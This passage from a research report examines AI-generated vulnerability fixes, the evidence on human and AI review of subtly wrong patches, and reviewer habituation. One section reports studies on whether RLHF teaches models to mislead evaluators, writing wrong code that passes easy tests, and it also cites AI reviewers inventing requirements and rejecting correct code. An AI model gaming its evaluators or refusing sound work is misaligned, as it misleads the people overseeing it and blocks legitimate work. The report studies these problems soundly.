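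*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted the results in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The ledger contained 7,349 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had announced. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity was left with 5,276 vulnerabilities, 217 of which the ledger listed as fixed.

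On a dashboard dated 2 November, Anthropic (2026) said it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and that, to its knowledge, 629 had been patched. That is about 12% of those disclosed, compared with about 4% by Garrity's count. The two sources almost agree on the number disclosed, since Garrity's categories imply 5,083. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

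Slow record-keeping could explain some of this difference. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had just updated the ledger for the first time since May. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, also by Garrity, describes a disclosure policy with a 90-day publication window, a 45-day wait after a patch, and possible extensions. A project could therefore fix a vulnerability weeks before the fix appears in the public record. Many reports may also have been new, since nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries appeared after Garrity's September count, although some could describe older findings.

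Maintainers' limited time is another likely cause. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Someone who knew cURL well had to determine this before anyone could write or review a fix. Anthropic is also short of review time. In October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

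Poor patches could also keep the count down, if maintainers receive fixes that don't work and reject them. The ledger doesn't show how often this happens because it counts vulnerabilities, not proposed patches. A low count is therefore weak evidence that AI writes bad fixes. Since a project that merged an incomplete fix would still appear to have fixed the vulnerability, a high count would be equally weak evidence that AI writes good ones.

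### Checking reports and supplying fixes

Checking AI findings before sending them can save maintainers time. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That averages about 16 reports per project, which a small team could plausibly work through. Checked reports spare maintainers the false alarms, but someone still has to write each patch and someone else has to review it.

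In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers also wrote the fixes, so maintainers received proposed fixes from specialists. This uses scarce expertise well if reviewing a fix is quicker than writing one, which is probably true of a small correction but less so of a vulnerability that can be exploited in several ways.

The programme also still required considerable specialist time. Both a security engineer and a maintainer reviewed each of the more than 130 merged patches, and engineers later spent more time confirming the 21 regressions that both had missed. Even with that effort, the number of patches is small compared with the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed, although the two programmes chose their work differently.

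## Projections: human detection as models improve

Forecasts about human review point in opposite directions. Optimists expect it to get easier, because better models will write fewer wrong patches and better tools will check more of them before a person looks. Pessimists expect it to get harder, because the remaining errors will be rarer and subtler, and reviewers who seldom find anything will stop looking. Both could be right, because they are talking about different parts of one product:

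wrong patches merged = patches reviewed × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers accept

Some developers surveyed twice for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they had become less cautious over time, while others said they spent more of their day asking whether code was correct and secure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* predicts that as code gets easier to generate, checking it will take up a larger share of the work, unless establishing correctness gets easier too.

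### Fewer wrong patches among those that pass

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares agents from 2025 and early 2026 on the same 63 crashes. The crashes came from synthetic vulnerabilities in 24 open-source projects, used in the final of AIxCC, a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of model and agent software, giving each up to three attempts to write a patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The team then checked by hand which patches were correct. The last row of the table is calculated from their rounded figures.

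| | 2025 baseline | Weakest in February 2026 | Best in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes correctly fixed, out of 63 | 33 | about 36 | about 45 |
| Share of plausible patches that were correct | about 62% | about 60% | about 80% |
| Plausible but wrong patches | about 20 | about 24 | about 11 |

The best agents improved a good deal, but the weakest were no more reliable than the baseline. Each combination ran only once, and picking the best of ten afterwards slightly overstates its performance. The vendors have since released newer models. Other results from 2026 can't extend the trend because they use different bugs and different standards of correctness (FLAWED's 26%, for example, covers vulnerabilities chosen for their difficulty). For ordinary Python bugs, Shen and colleagues found in a larger count that 18.6% of passing SWE-bench Verified patches fail the stronger tests, close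 to the one in five given earlier.

The 145 wrong patches in Team Atlanta's test contained familiar errors. The most common was a change to normal behaviour (55 patches), followed by suppressing the symptom (38) and a guard that was too weak (28). In a task based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, many agents sized a memory operation using a length taken from the packet itself, which an attacker could choose. A reviewer has to know where the length comes from to see the problem. The pessimists' forecast depends on such errors being harder to spot than those of 2025, but the test doesn't show whether they were.

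### What happens if reviewers relax

Reviewer B from the first section accepts 70% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Reviewer A accepts 90% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, with nearly the same sensitivity but a more lenient threshold. In the table, B first reviews 100 plausible patches with the 2025 share of wrong ones, then 100 with the lowest share from 2026. In the last case, B becomes as lenient as A.

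| | 38% wrong, B unchanged | 20% wrong, B unchanged | 20% wrong, B as lenient as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 11.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Correct patches accepted | 43.4 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong patches as a share of those accepted | 21% | 10% | 14% |

The number of wrong patches merged falls by almost half if B stays equally careful, but ends up slightly higher than before if B relaxes. An increase in the number of patches can also cancel the gain. If B stays equally careful but receives twice as many patches, as reviewers did at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, B also merges 12 wrong ones.

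Someone who already reviews like A can't lose the whole gain by relaxing, because A would have merged about 23 of the 38 wrong patches in 2025, and now there are only 20 wrong patches to merge.

Reviewers should become more lenient as models improve, except where a missed fault can do far more harm than a wrongly rejected patch, as in login code. When 38% of patches are wrong, B's strictness is justified if merging a wrong patch does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That threshold is 2.7 when 20% are wrong, as before, and would be nearly 13 at 5%.

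### Rare targets in visual search

The idea that people overlook rare errors comes mostly from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among distractors, such as a T among Ls, a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

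*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. A leading explanation is that rarity makes people require more evidence before reporting a target. The same theory includes a second threshold, for how long people search before giving up. Either threshold could apply to a reviewer reading a diff. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices in the size of this shift, so there is no particular reason to expect senior engineers to be immune to it.

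The average effect is probably exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in only 2% to 5% of trials, and few had them in more than 10%. Wrong patches, at one in five, are more common than that, so the effect may matter more for future models than for the ones tested so far.

Code review also differs from the laboratory in feedback. In the experiments, the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and in a few tasks it appeared only then. Code reviewers seldom find out quickly that they approved a bad patch, so the shift could be smaller in code review, although reviewers might learn much the same thing from months without an incident.

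The evidence on remedies is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A company that plants known faults among real patches would learn what its reviewers miss, but the faults might not keep them alert. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the problem to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

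### Whether the same thing happens with code

No experiment on code seems to have varied only the share of wrong patches and measured the effect on detection. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

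Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). When the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24, but with one correct task in between they fixed only 1 of 11. Alertness may therefore wear off after a single correct task. The evidence for this is limited, since those 11 tasks came from six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants did no better after seeing a visible failure than before it.

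The same experiment found that expertise helped, unlike most of the experiments with working developers. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How much they used AI agents made no difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough. But participants could run and edit the code, which gave skilled people more opportunity to use their skills than a questionnaire does.

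*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their first reviews and their latest. The pull requests hadn't become shorter, and approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

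The researchers think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents also received updates during those months, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. If it did, approving more of it was reasonable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady rise in approvals, but not the decline in the language of review comments that its authors had expected from bored reviewers.

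Better models may also change what reviewers look for. If reviewers come to trust AI code more, more of them may check it for style instead of logic, as the more trusting participants did in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues.

### Wrong programs that pass simple checks

Training could make errors harder to see even if reviewers stay just as careful. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards output that people rate highly, so a model might learn to satisfy the raters without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models of the time on reading questions and programming problems.

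In the programming part, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose these because a pilot had shown that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

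The students accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% afterward, while the share of its programs that were correct barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the difference. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. One of them passed 27% of the problem's full test suite. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but it often failed the first test a student tried.

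This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much today's models do it. A simpler worry doesn't depend on those figures. When a tool keeps only the patches that pass easy tests, any remaining errors are ones those tests miss.

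Also in 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, used language models to write critiques of code for human evaluators. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, cites that paper for the drawback that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or focus too much on trivial ones. Wen and colleagues complained that researchers had rarely tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors. More recent studies of AI reviewers have looked at both problems.

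### AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches

Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review their 90 Django patches, 55 of them wrong by the corrected labels. The models could read the project, run commands and write tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
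|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% | 11% |

At high effort, Opus had a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about −0.7, meaning it had decent sensitivity but a strong tendency to accept patches. A stricter threshold might therefore catch more wrong ones. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, accepting only those that Opus approves at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. Each review cost about 12 cents. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate.

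Opus also seemed to remember the official fixes to many of these bugs from its training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review drew on such a memory, and 46% otherwise. Harder patches could explain some of that gap, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer who knows the right answer will notice where a patch departs from it.

Earlier in 2026, the main complaint about AI reviewers was that they rejected too much correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. Jin and Chen called this overcorrection. The models tended to report logic errors that weren't there or invent requirements.

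Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that they rejected far fewer correct programs. Under the original scoring, they rejected 20% of programs labeled correct when asked to explain and fix, compared with an average of 61% in the original results. Many of those programs turned out to be faulty. With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and fix.

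Farrag's AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, a far smaller share than Shen's reviewers accepted. The studies used different models, but the difference in tasks is the likelier reason. Farrag's programs were short and had planted bugs that made them fail a test, while Shen's patches belonged to a large project and had already passed its tests. An AI reviewer's score on planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect subtly wrong fixes, and the same may be true of people.

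The usefulness of a review tool's comments is also a poor guide to how many defects it finds. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third. The paper recommends using such tools to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

Using a second model as the reviewer helps only sometimes. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried this on 116 programming-contest problems, without letting the reviewer run code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and rewrote drafts by Codex GPT-5.5, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Codex reviewed and rewrote Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because Codex repaired three drafts and broke 13. This is probably because Claude was the better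 programmer on these problems. Team Atlanta had more success asking a model to choose among several agents' finished patches. On the difficult cases, this almost always gave more correct fixes than the best single agent.

### Whether people look past an AI review

AI review changes which patches reach the human reviewer. Suppose that Opus at high effort screens 100 plausible patches, 20 of them wrong, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's.

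| Who reviews | Wrong patches merged | Correct patches merged |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 6 | 56 |
| AI, then B | 2.7 | 53 |
| AI, then B as lenient as A | 5.5 | 68 |
| AI alone | 9 | 75 |

In this example, a reviewer who relaxes because of the AI still does slightly better than a careful reviewer without it, but one who approves everything the AI passes does worse. These results assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, which is optimistic. A missing line is probably hard for both to notice, and the more their mistakes overlap, the less the second check helps.

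AI review can make a person's job easier by giving them something specific to check. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a greatest common divisor function and traced the inputs 35 and 21 to the point where the function called itself endlessly. A beginner can run that example and see that the objection is right. An AI review that finds no bug gives the person nothing specific to check, and may suggest that the code is correct.

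People might also look only where the review points. Some evidence suggests that their attention is easy to steer. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment without AI, 106 people reviewed a change with two defects in different files. File order affected whether they found one of the defects, though not clearly the other, and more than 70% denied that position had influenced them. More direct evidence comes from the expert developers described earlier, since a language model's comments led them only to more low-severity problems.

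A reassuring, confidently worded summary can also discourage careful review, as one person in the study by Latif and colleagues described. The same study recorded a fix that silently disabled input validation. The program still worked in a demonstration, and only reading the code revealed the problem.

Review speed is easier to measure than detection. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, but did not measure detection. People's pull requests got through review faster, but maintainers received more submissions at first.

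Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's might keep them checking fixes themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such measures can raise average performance in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. A proper test would need to run for weeks rather than an hour.

### From reading code to judging specifications

Stronger tests and machine-checked proofs could replace some of the reading. A proof can cover every input, not just the ones chosen for a test. For the faulty path check, the specification might require every path the function returns to be inside the target directory. Nobody could prove this of the version without the final slash, even if nobody had thought of a neighbouring directory called `app-secret`. But a person would still have to decide whether "inside" includes the directory itself, as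 some archives need, and whether an attacker could replace a folder with a link after the check has run.

Shen and colleagues' patches show how much can depend on such decisions. A model that reread the bug reports classified only six of the 55 wrong patches as clearly breaking a requirement and left 14 undecided. Most of the rest were the 32 doubtful cases mentioned in the first section. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of more effort for Opus is no longer statistically significant. People should repeat these judgements, although deciding what a vague bug report requires is a different task from finding a mistake in a diff.

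Someone also has to check the tests and reference solutions used to judge programs. Farrag found that the tests released with one of Jin and Chen's benchmarks defined their assertions but never ran them. In another case, the reference solution had the same defect as the program it was used to judge.

People may not find specifications easier to judge than code. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were small specifications, and programmers missed about half of the wrong ones. A proof tool could take over checking whether the code meets the specification, but it can't detect that the specification itself is wrong. Knowing what the program is supposed to do would then matter more than skill at reading a diff, which should favour maintainers over equally skilled outsiders.
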